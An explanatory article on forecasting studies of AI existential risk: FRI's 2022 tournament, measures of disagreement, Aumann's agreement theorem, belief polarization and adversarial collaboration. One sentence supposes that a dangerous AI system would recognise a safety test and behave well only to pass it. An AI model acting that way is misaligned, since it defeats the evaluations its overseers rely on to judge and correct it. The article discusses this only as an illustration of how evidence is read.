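# Does hearing the other side reduce forecasters' disagreement about existential risk from AI?

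## The disagreement and how to tell whether it has narrowed

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or damages civilization so badly that it never recovers. People who have thought hard about this risk give very different odds. In April 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict uncertain events, brought together eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants to debate it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median skeptic began with a 0.1% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant with 25%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a wider gap between two well-known individuals, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann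 LeCun, who considers the probability effectively zero.

Such numbers, nicknamed P(doom), now circulate well beyond specialists. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Conversation seems like it should be able to reduce a 250-fold gap, since one side may have missed arguments that the other knows well, or may have rarely faced a capable opponent. Since 2022 researchers have tested this by recruiting people who disagree, having them argue for weeks or months, and comparing their forecasts before and after. Whether the disagreement shrinks depends a good deal on how one measures it, and forecasts can move closer for reasons unrelated to argument.

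### What a probability of doom means

A coin's probability of landing heads has an obvious link to counting, because about half of many tosses land heads. Whether AI destroys humanity by 2100 will be settled only once, so there are no repeated trials to count. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* discusses the same difficulty using Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. A strict frequentist, who defines probability as a long-run rate, can say nothing rigorous about that single election. Someone who believes in propensities thinks Clinton had a real, objective chance of winning, but a prediction market that jumps from 60% to 80% in a week can hardly be measuring that chance.

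Forecasting studies treat a probability as a degree of belief, and the classic way to define one is through a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a person's degree of belief in an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the ticket pays a dollar in the event of catastrophe, a forecaster who puts the risk at 25% would consider 25 cents a fair price, while one who puts it at 0.1% would pay a tenth of a cent.

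Nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end, such as the one a man in Britain placed during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid a million pounds. Some philosophers get around this by asking what price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not anyone places it. That keeps the definition but removes the real stakes, and a forecast of extinction still only describes someone's state of mind. The rules of probability constrain how one person's beliefs fit together, but they leave the starting point mostly open, so two people can hold 0.1% and 25% without either having made a mistake in reasoning.

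Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such numbers should not be used in policy. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past events resemble AI extinction closely enough to provide such records. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that the alternative is a word like "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. That reply is sufficient for studying persuasion, because even if 25% is a poor guide to the actual danger, a participant's drop to 15% after a conversation is evidence about the conversation's effect. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still has some force, though, because an estimate based on little evidence may change from day to day for no reason.

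A single probability also leaves out how much a forecaster thinks is unknown. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. A forecaster who assumes that the three hidden faces resemble the visible ones will put the chance of a star at one in three. Lohn similarly divides opinion about AI into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance, which together add up to one. The probability of catastrophe is then C / (C + N). Skeptics with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995 arrive at 0.1%, while concerned participants with the same C but N = 0.0015 arrive at 25%. The two groups would see equally strong evidence for catastrophe but differ over the evidence against it and over how much anyone knows. Nobody asked the participants for C and N, so this is only a possibility, but two people could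 come to agree about the case for doom while their forecasts stayed far apart.

### Who makes the forecasts, and of what

Superforecasters, a term from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, are generalists with top records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most of the questions behind those records resolve within about two years. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question in one large competition stayed open for 214 days. Domain experts are people whom organizers choose for their knowledge of a particular risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts in FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) as mostly people from academic departments, research labs and think tanks.

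These labels don't exactly match "skeptic" and "concerned". Two of the eleven skeptics in 2023 were domain experts, and several concerned participants had strong public forecasting records. Neither credential is enough to decide whom to trust about 2100. Skill at predicting the next few months may not carry over to predicting decades ahead, and experts on a danger may have chosen to study it because they already feared it.

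Checking which event people forecast is as important as checking who made the forecasts. The tournament's definitions of catastrophe and extinction, given by Rose Hadshar and FRI, differ from the "existential catastrophe" of the 2023 study and from the philosopher Toby Ord's use of the same phrase.

| Outcome | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe (XPT, 2022) | More than 10% of humans die within five years |
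| Extinction (XPT, 2022) | The human population falls below 5,000 |
| Existential catastrophe (FRI, 2023) | Humanity goes extinct; or, beginning before 2100, world output stays under $1 trillion a year, or population under one million, for at least a million years |
| Existential catastrophe (Ord, 2020) | Humanity permanently loses its long-term potential |

If AI killed all but 20,000 people, that would be a catastrophe but not extinction under the XPT's definitions. It would be an existential catastrophe under the 2023 study's definition only if the survivors later died out, or if either population or world output stayed below the study's limits for at least a million years. If AI ruled over billions of healthy but powerless people, that might meet Ord's definition but none of the others.

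The size of a disagreement depends on the question. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the tournament's experts were about six times as worried as its superforecasters about extinction from any cause, but only about twice as worried about a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. If researchers asked about extinction at the start of a study and catastrophe at the end, forecasters could appear to converge even if no one had changed their mind.

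### Percentage points, log-odds and averages

Two hypothetical forecasters start at 0.1% and 20%, and after a month of discussion they are at 0.05% and 15%. The gap between them has shrunk by about a quarter in percentage points, but the higher forecast has gone from 200 times the lower one to 300 times.

The log-odds gap reflects that change in ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the gap is the difference between two people's log-odds.

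| | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Percentage-point gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 | 5.52 |
| After | 0.05% | 15% | 14.95 | 5.87 |

The lower forecaster halved an already tiny probability, which is a small change in percentage points but a large one in log-odds. A gap can also grow in percentage points while shrinking in log-odds. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* gives an example in which one person starts at one in a million and another at 10%. After an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day, they move to one in a thousand and 10.2%. Their gap grows from just under 10 percentage points to 10.1, while the log-odds gap falls from 11.6 to 4.7.

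Percentage points matter to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected losses depend on them. Log-odds are better for studying persuasion. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that reflects how much better the evidence fits catastrophe than no catastrophe. In log-odds this multiplication becomes addition, so evidence that two people interpret the same way moves both by the same amount. Suppose the forecasters at 0.1% and 20% hear the same reassuring news and both halve their odds, to about 0.05% and 11.1%. The gap between them falls from 19.9 to 11.1 percentage points, although they interpreted the news identically and their gap in log-odds is unchanged. Good news that everybody accepts can therefore look like convergence when disagreement is measured in percentage points, and bad news can look like polarization.

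Log-odds have their own weakness at very low probabilities. A skeptic who goes from one in a billion to one in a million moves 6.9 units, more than the distance between 0.1% and 20%, yet probably few people could explain how a one-in-a-billion belief differs from a one-in-a-million one. Karger conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

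Summarizing a group's forecasts also requires a choice between the median (the middle forecast) and the mean, which can move in opposite directions. Five people at 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 3% have a median of 0.1% and a mean of 0.69%. If their forecasts after discussion are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 2%, the median has doubled and the mean has fallen by about a quarter. One could honestly report either that the group became more worried or that it became less worried. In a small group, one person's forecast can greatly change the mean, while the median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. The two can also differ widely in large samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median was 5%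 and their mean was 16.2%. With only eleven people on each side, the best remedy is to publish every individual's forecasts.

### Crediting argument with the change

If the gap narrows on a measure the researchers chose in advance, they need forecasts from the same people before and after to attribute the change to argument, since people may misremember where they began. They also need a comparison group of similar people who forecast on the same two dates but never hear the other side, because news during that time could change both groups' forecasts. If the gap between opponents falls by five percentage points among those who talked and by four among those who didn't, the researchers can attribute only about one point to argument. Assigning people to the groups at random keeps the more open-minded from all ending up in the discussions. A stricter design would have the comparison group spend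 the same number of hours reading and thinking alone, because long thought might change a forecast by itself.

Selecting people for extreme views adds a subtler problem, regression toward the mean. For example, ninety people might all have a settled view of 10% but be equally likely to answer 5%, 10% or 15% on any given day. A recruiter looking for worried participants would keep the thirty or so who answered 15%. If the recruiter asked them again a month later, with no discussion in between, their answers would average about 10%. People who qualified with unusually low answers would likewise tend to give higher ones later, so two opposed groups' forecasts can move closer together without any discussion.

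This drift matters because studies of AI risk recruit people with extreme forecasts. FRI looked for skeptics who had forecast under 1% in the tournament and for concerned participants whom it expected to forecast above 10%. Researchers can guard against the drift by selecting people on one forecast and using a new one as the starting point, once most of the temporary fluctuation has gone. They can also recruit a comparison group by the same rule. Both groups should then drift alike, so the drift cancels out when they are compared.

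### Agreement, understanding and accuracy

Two forecasters agree more when their forecasts are closer together. They understand each other better when each can state the other's reasons in a way the other would accept. Neither change guarantees that their forecasts are more accurate.

People often understand an opposing view without coming to agree with it. Rosenberg and colleagues found that in 2023 each side could summarize the other's best arguments but still disagreed. Their project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had gone through such projects in their own fields. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted and 24% that they had not. About 41% gave answers that the researchers classed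 as complicated, sometimes because the work had shown when each side's theory held.

A forecaster may also be able to recite an opponent's arguments without knowing how much weight people give them. Researchers can test this knowledge by asking forecasters to predict other people's forecasts, a skill they call intersubjective accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk in the tournament overestimated others' long-range forecasts.

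Agreement can make forecasts less accurate. If two forecasters start at 0.1% and 20% and settle on 5%, but the evidence supports 0.1%, the one who started there has become less accurate. Disagreement can also be useful, because independent errors partly cancel when forecasts are combined. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of the tournament participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. Forecasters lose that benefit if discussion leads them all to the same error.

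It is much harder to find out whether anyone's forecasts about extinction are accurate. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that feedback in the field is slow and that there are few good proxies for long-run outcomes. Researchers can score nearer-term questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall, and the institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

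A longer record might not help much. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score, a standard measure based on squared errors.

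## Why discussion was expected to bring forecasters together (before 2022)

In theory, two rational people who keep telling each other their probabilities should end up with the same one. This expectation is based on *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence.

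Two people have a common prior if, before either learned anything private, they agreed on the probability of every possible state of the world. Both must then revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Their revised probabilities are common knowledge if both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. According to Aumann, two people meet this condition if they tell each other their probabilities and trust each other.

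Two people can reach agreement by sharing their estimates, without describing their evidence. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where both people start by treating every bias as equally likely. Someone who has seen h heads in n tosses puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (h + 1) / (n + 2). Each person makes one private toss. One gets heads and says 2/3, while the other gets tails and says 1/3. Each can work out from the other's estimate what the other saw, so both move to 1/2.

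If neither person knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange of estimates may not be enough for them to agree. Someone who hears "2/3" can't tell whether it reflects one toss or four, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. Aumann's theorem implies that if they keep announcing revised estimates, the estimates will eventually match.

The proof depends on averaging. If Bob's probability of 1/3 is common knowledge, then he would say 1/3 in every situation that either of them considers possible, or thinks the other might consider possible, and so on. His average over all those situations is therefore 1/3. If Carly's probability of 1/2 were also common knowledge, her average over the same situations would be 1/2. But with a common prior the two averages must be equal, so Bob's and Carly's probabilities can't differ if both are common knowledge.

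### Announcing numbers until they match

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives a longer example, which is easiest to picture as an urn with balls numbered 1 to 9. Someone draws a ball. Bob learns only whether its number is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Carly learns only whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's hints work, and both want the probability that the ball is a 3 or a 4. The ball is a 1.

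| Round | Bob | Carly | What they learn from the announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Nothing new. Carly already knew that Bob's hint was 1–3 or 4–6, and Bob already knew that Carly's was 1–4. |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Carly learns that Bob's hint was 1–3. With 4–6, Bob would have realized that the ball was a 4 and said 1. |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | They agree, and further announcements change nothing. |

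In the second round both people repeat their estimates, but Carly learns something from Bob not changing his. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and each has a finite number of possible hints. Liang notes that the number of steps is always smaller than the two people's possible hints added together, which is six here.

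Agreement can still take a long time. Two rational people can repeat the same opposed numbers any number of times before suddenly agreeing. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite series of announcements could be the start of a rational conversation, unless someone claims complete certainty and the other person doesn't immediately agree. So if two forecasters still say 0.1% and 25% after two months, that isn't enough to conclude that either is irrational.

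*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, showed that the number of messages two people need to exchange to agree doesn't depend on how much they know. The result went against his earlier suspicion that real people fail to agree because they run out of time. To agree within a distance ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, two people need at most on the order of 1 / (δε²) messages. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is about 1,000 messages to get within ten percentage points with 90% probability, and about 100,000 to get within one point. Even one point is a loose standard for rare events, since forecasts of 0.1% and 0.9% would meet it.

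Aaronson also shows how little such conversations resemble human ones. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. In an ordinary conversation, Alice might expect Bob to go up to 10% or 15% out of politeness. But if both meet the theorem's assumptions, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. Bob may know something that leads him to 85% or 95%, but Alice can't predict whether his estimate will be higher or lower than hers.

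People can agree perfectly and still hold useful information they haven't shared. In a second example from Liang, recast here with four balls numbered 1 to 4, one person learns that the ball drawn is low (1 or 2) and the other that it is odd (1 or 3). Asked for the probability that it is a 1 or a 4, both say 1/2, and hearing each other's answer would not change either estimate. If they told each other "low" and "odd", they would know that the ball was a 1. This is a good reason to have forecasters discuss their evidence as well as exchange numbers.

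### Where real forecasters depart from the theorem

Of the theorem's assumptions, critics doubt the common prior most. Aumann credits the economist John Harsanyi with the view that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admits that the theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions continue to disagree. He also warns that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if the differences in priors are "innate".

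If skeptical and concerned forecasters differ only in their priors, discussing evidence won't reduce their disagreement much. Evidence that both sides interpret the same way multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the odds of a forecaster who started at 25% would stay 333 times those of one who started at 0.1%.

Aaronson, following Cowen and Hanson, considers where different priors come from by imagining going back before each influence on a person, such as friends or teachers, until only genes are left. If other genes would have given someone the opposite opinion, it is hard to see why they should favor their own opinion. That is a reason for humility, but it doesn't show which prior to adopt instead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the assumption of identical priors problematic and observe that people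 often still disagree about whether a project is worthwhile after thorough briefings and joint deliberation.

The theorem also requires each person to trust the other's reasoning. In the coin example, if the second person suspects that the first would say "2/3" whatever the toss showed, the announcement contains no information, and staying at 1/3 is reasonable. Aumann mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. A concerned forecaster might explain a skeptic's 0.1% this way. The skeptic might reply that people who choose to study AI risk were already frightened of it. Neither would then treat the other's number as a summary of evidence.

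### When the same evidence moves people apart

Two people can also weigh evidence differently because they hold different background beliefs. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. Both see the same high cholesterol result, and both become more confident in their original diagnosis. This can be rational if they also disagree about the patient's blood sugar. High cholesterol might be typical of Disease 1 when blood sugar is low and of Disease 2 when it is high.

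Suppose, for example, that the test shows high cholesterol 80% of the time in those two combinations and 20% of the time in the other two.

| | Dr. A | Dr. B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that blood sugar is low | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a high result if Disease 1 | 74% | 26% |
| Chance of a high result if Disease 2 | 26% | 74% |
| Belief in Disease 1 before the test | 60% | 40% |
| Belief in Disease 1 after the test | 81% | 19% |

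The doctors agree completely about how the test works, but the gap between their estimates grows from 20 to 62 percentage points. If they also agreed about blood sugar, their estimates would have to move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues point out that this rules out estimates moving toward each other from both sides, as well as moving apart in opposite directions. So when a skeptic's forecast rises and a concerned forecaster's falls after they read the same material, they must also have disagreed about some background question.

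Such questions about AI are easy to think of. If a system behaves well in a safety test, that should reassure someone who thinks a dangerous system would fail, but it might make someone more worried if they think a dangerous system would recognize the test and take special care to pass.

People can even diverge on several questions at once. In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2025) considers two people who are unsure whether liberal or conservative policies are better on the economy and on immigration. The first gives a probability of 3/8 to the liberal answer being right on both issues, 1/4 to each mixed combination, and 1/8 to the conservative answer being right on both. Their probability for the liberal answer is therefore 5/8 on each issue. The second person has the same probabilities with liberal and conservative swapped, which puts the liberal answer at 3/8 on each issue. Both then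 learn that the mixed combinations are impossible. The first person's probability for the liberal answer rises to 3/4 on each issue, and the second's falls to 1/4, although the news favored neither side. A debate could have a similar effect if it convinced two forecasters that rapid AI progress and loss of control go together, without settling whether either will happen.

Danenberg cites an earlier proof that the same evidence can push two Bayesians in opposite directions, away from each other, only if they are uncertain about more than one quantity. With more unknowns, people can come to agree more in some ways and less in others. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a model in which two people's overall sets of beliefs become more alike while their probabilities for the disputed claim move apart.

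Psychologists have seen people's views diverge in experiments. In a 1979 study, which Jern and colleagues reanalyze, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies with opposite conclusions about whether it deters crime. Supporters came away more convinced that it does, and opponents came away less convinced. The usual explanation is bias, but Jern and colleagues show that the pattern could be rational if participants thought that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most researchers disagreed with them. A study supporting a participant's own side would then be more surprising, and so more informative, than one opposing it.

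That defense has a limit, which the philosopher Kevin Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization*. A standard Bayesian's current opinion must equal their best estimate of their future opinion. Someone who enters a debate expecting to come out more convinced breaks this rule, whatever their background beliefs. We can't use the theory to predict whether discussion will bring forecasters together without knowing what they expect and why they disagree, so the practical record matters more.

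### Delphi panels and forecasting teams

Aumann mentions a "practical" method for reaching agreement, the Delphi technique, which originated at RAND, an American research organization, in the late 1940s. Participants answer a question anonymously. A coordinator sends them a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the participants answer again, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for people to change their minds without embarrassment and harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate.

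Delphi's results for accuracy are fairly good. Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions. Some compared it with "statistical groups", which pool the answers of people who never interact. Delphi groups did better in twelve of these studies, worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so some of the improvement may come from structure in general. These counts also don't measure how large the improvements were.

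Answers usually move closer together over the rounds, but that alone doesn't show that people are learning, because participants often move toward the majority. *Delphi Critique* calls the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and objects that experts' answers are mostly indistinguishable from laypeople's. Some participants also change their answers just because they have had more time to think.

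Whether following the majority helps depends on whether the people who change their answers were wrong. Suppose five people answer 20, 90, 100, 110 and 300, and the first and last then move to 100. If the truth is 100, the group has corrected its two worst errors, but if the truth is 300, the only person who was right has abandoned the correct answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart only when they know the truth, which nobody yet does for extinction by 2100. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, used questions with known answers, such as the height of the tallest building and the percentage of American deaths due to heart attacks. They collected independent estimates before letting some participants interact, and studied accuracy, consensus and confidence as separate outcomes.

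The most encouraging evidence from real forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led in a tournament that a US intelligence agency funded from 2011. In its first year, the project randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others in online teams. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that the teams were on average 23% more accurate. The project later put its best performers in teams together, and they became about 50% more accurate than the year before. The first figure is better evidence for teamwork because the assignment was random, while the top performers may have improved partly because they were working harder. Both figures measure accuracy, and a team can become more accurate without its members agreeing more.

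These forecasters' questions resolved soon, often within months, so they learned whether they had been wrong and which teammates to trust. The agreement theorem assumes that people take each other's forecasts seriously, and a good record gives them a reason to do so even when a forecast is surprising. People forecasting extinction by 2100 get no such feedback, which may help explain why participants in FRI's 2022 tournament failed to converge.

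### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists with rival theories can also argue for years, typically through published criticisms and replies, without settling anything. In the 1980s the organizational psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez instead designed experiments together to find out why they had obtained conflicting results about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later championed this approach under the name adversarial collaboration. In an early example from 2001, with Mellers as arbiter, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig tested whether people make fewer errors in judging probability when a question asks about frequencies.

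In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on a test that both consider fair before they see the results, which makes an unwelcome outcome harder to dismiss. A neutral arbiter often helps settle disputes about the design or runs the analysis. FRI's later study of AI risk borrowed the idea, but the record of such collaborations elsewhere gave little reason to expect dramatic changes of mind.

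In the 2025 survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about ten of the 29 respondents reported a clear shift in beliefs. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". None said the results fit their opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their mind enough.

Even this may be too favorable, because the survey missed the collaborations that collapsed. The researchers contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had been published or was nearly finished. The survey also relied on people's memories of whether they had changed their minds, rather than measuring their beliefs before and after. However, an arbiter of several projects thought the results hadn't justified a complete change of mind, because they tended to show that both sides had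 exaggerated.

A more recent collaboration shows how people can agree about the data and still disagree about what it means. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...*, tested whether conservatives are more rigid thinkers than liberals. The adversaries listed 44 ways to measure rigidity, but the only one they all accepted was how far people revise a belief after seeing evidence. Across two studies with 6,181 participants, conservatives revised their beliefs very slightly less. The adversaries agreed on the size and direction of the effect, but they hadn't agreed beforehand on how large it had to be to matter. They concluded that supporters of either theory could reasonably say the result supported them.

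*Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) says that adversarial collaborations are rare and often end with a call for more research. They can work better when the question is narrow. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute over why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Two camps helped design two experiments, and their confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the convergence was due to the format and how much to the data.

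People who disagree about extinction can't settle the matter with an experiment, but they can look for a crux, a nearer-term question whose answer they expect to change their long-term forecasts. They can then decide in advance how much each answer should change those forecasts.

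## The 2022 tournament: four months of debate with prizes for persuading

In the summer of 2021, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to run a large forecasting tournament about threats to human survival. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* had recently estimated the probability of each main threat, and many people cited his numbers, although they were one philosopher's judgments. Karger said in the Rodriguez and Harris podcast episode that he and Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group of people about all these risks at once. They also wanted to learn how to get people who disagree about the risks to debate them well. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Before it began, Karger hoped that people would agree more once they had thought about the risks together.

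### Recruits, teams and prizes

FRI brought together 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar's summary of the AI results swaps the 89 and the 80, but it also counts AI risk forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

To find experts, the organizers wrote to think tanks, university departments and company labs, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them had expertise. The 80 they chose were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run threats in general. AI specialists got the most places because the tournament had the most questions about AI.

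Karger calls this a convenience sample, since it contains only people willing to give up four months. He suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to prevent disasters to forecast them. Three superforecasters told him that they didn't find the risks worth forecasting and would rather do crosswords or read. If many people of both kinds stayed away, the real gap between experts and superforecasters is wider than the tournament measured. Another bias works in the opposite direction, because about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

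The organizers spent about six months writing definitions so that people who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event. Every participant forecast the main risks, including AI and nuclear war, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with the expert teams mixing all the fields, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team to debate. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and reasoning, and everyone could revise once more. The discussion took place in writing on an online platform and ran to more than five million words. Participants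 typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024).

Because of this order, participants talked to people like themselves before they met the other side. The change between their first and last forecasts therefore combines the effects of both kinds of discussion, and only changes in the later stages could show the effect of opponents' arguments.

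FRI offered participants money for three things. For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, it set aside funds to reward accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the highest expected payment when they report what they really believe. A small payment in 2100 would not motivate people in 2022, so for the long-range questions FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts without payment, then earned money for accurately predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. FRI also rewarded persuasive writing. Teammates voted on who had contributed the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

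None of these payments depended on whether participants changed an opponent's forecast of extinction or their own. Voting for useful comments comes close to rewarding persuasion, but people can find a comment useful because it gives them a better argument for what they already think. In the second stage, all the voters were in the writer's own group.

### Where the two groups ended up

The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. For a single risk, "experts" means the specialists in that risk, and for extinction or catastrophe from any cause, it means all the experts in the tournament.

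| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humans | 4% | 10.25% |
| A natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humans | 3.62% | 8.14% |
| Asteroids or other non-human causes bring extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% |
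| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups gave nearly the same answer on asteroids and similar dangers, where forecasters can count past events in the geological record, so the experts weren't simply gloomier about everything. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed the same pattern in *The Extinction Tournament*, his July 2023 review on Astral Codex Ten. Both groups extrapolated sensibly from past data on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies, but they disagreed about things that had never happened.

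They didn't differ much over how soon AI would become capable, either. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed more about how such systems would affect the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

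Participants were similarly divided in their written arguments. Skeptics doubted that an AI could kill people in very remote places or would have any reason to make the effort, and they expected humans to defend themselves and to keep risky systems away from anything critical. Worried participants replied that extinction could happen in many ways, that an AI would need to succeed only once, and that people would hand over control because it was efficient.

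These differences can change the conclusions people draw from the forecasts. Clancy asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that it may make engineered pandemics easier. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. Faster science can look like a mistake if one uses the experts' figure, but with the superforecasters' figure it looks worthwhile unless one puts an enormous value on humanity's distant future.

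### How far anybody moved

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the whole tournament. The clearest exception was the question of whether AI would cause extinction by 2100.

| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Percentage-point gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast, made alone | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 2.54 |
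| Final forecast | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 2.09 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds. The experts' figure was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and about eight times at the end. Karger treats the two ratios as roughly the same and says that anyone who cares only about ratios shouldn't see much convergence here.

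Both groups' medians fell, so all the narrowing came from the experts. If each side had learned from the other, the superforecasters should have become more worried, but they moved slightly further away from where the experts had started.

Both groups lowered their odds, so a common influence may have reassured them both. Karger suggests that it might have been the news at the time, since people were starting to pay more attention to AI safety. If such an influence cut everyone's odds by about a quarter, the amount by which the superforecasters' median fell, it would have brought the experts from 6% down to about 4.6%. The superforecasters' arguments would then account for only the remaining fall to 3%. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how close this is to the truth.

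Karger is also cautious about the statistics. The narrowing is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the test assumes that each person's forecast is independent of everyone else's. The forecasters had been talking to their teammates for months, so thirty forecasts may contain much less information than thirty independent ones.

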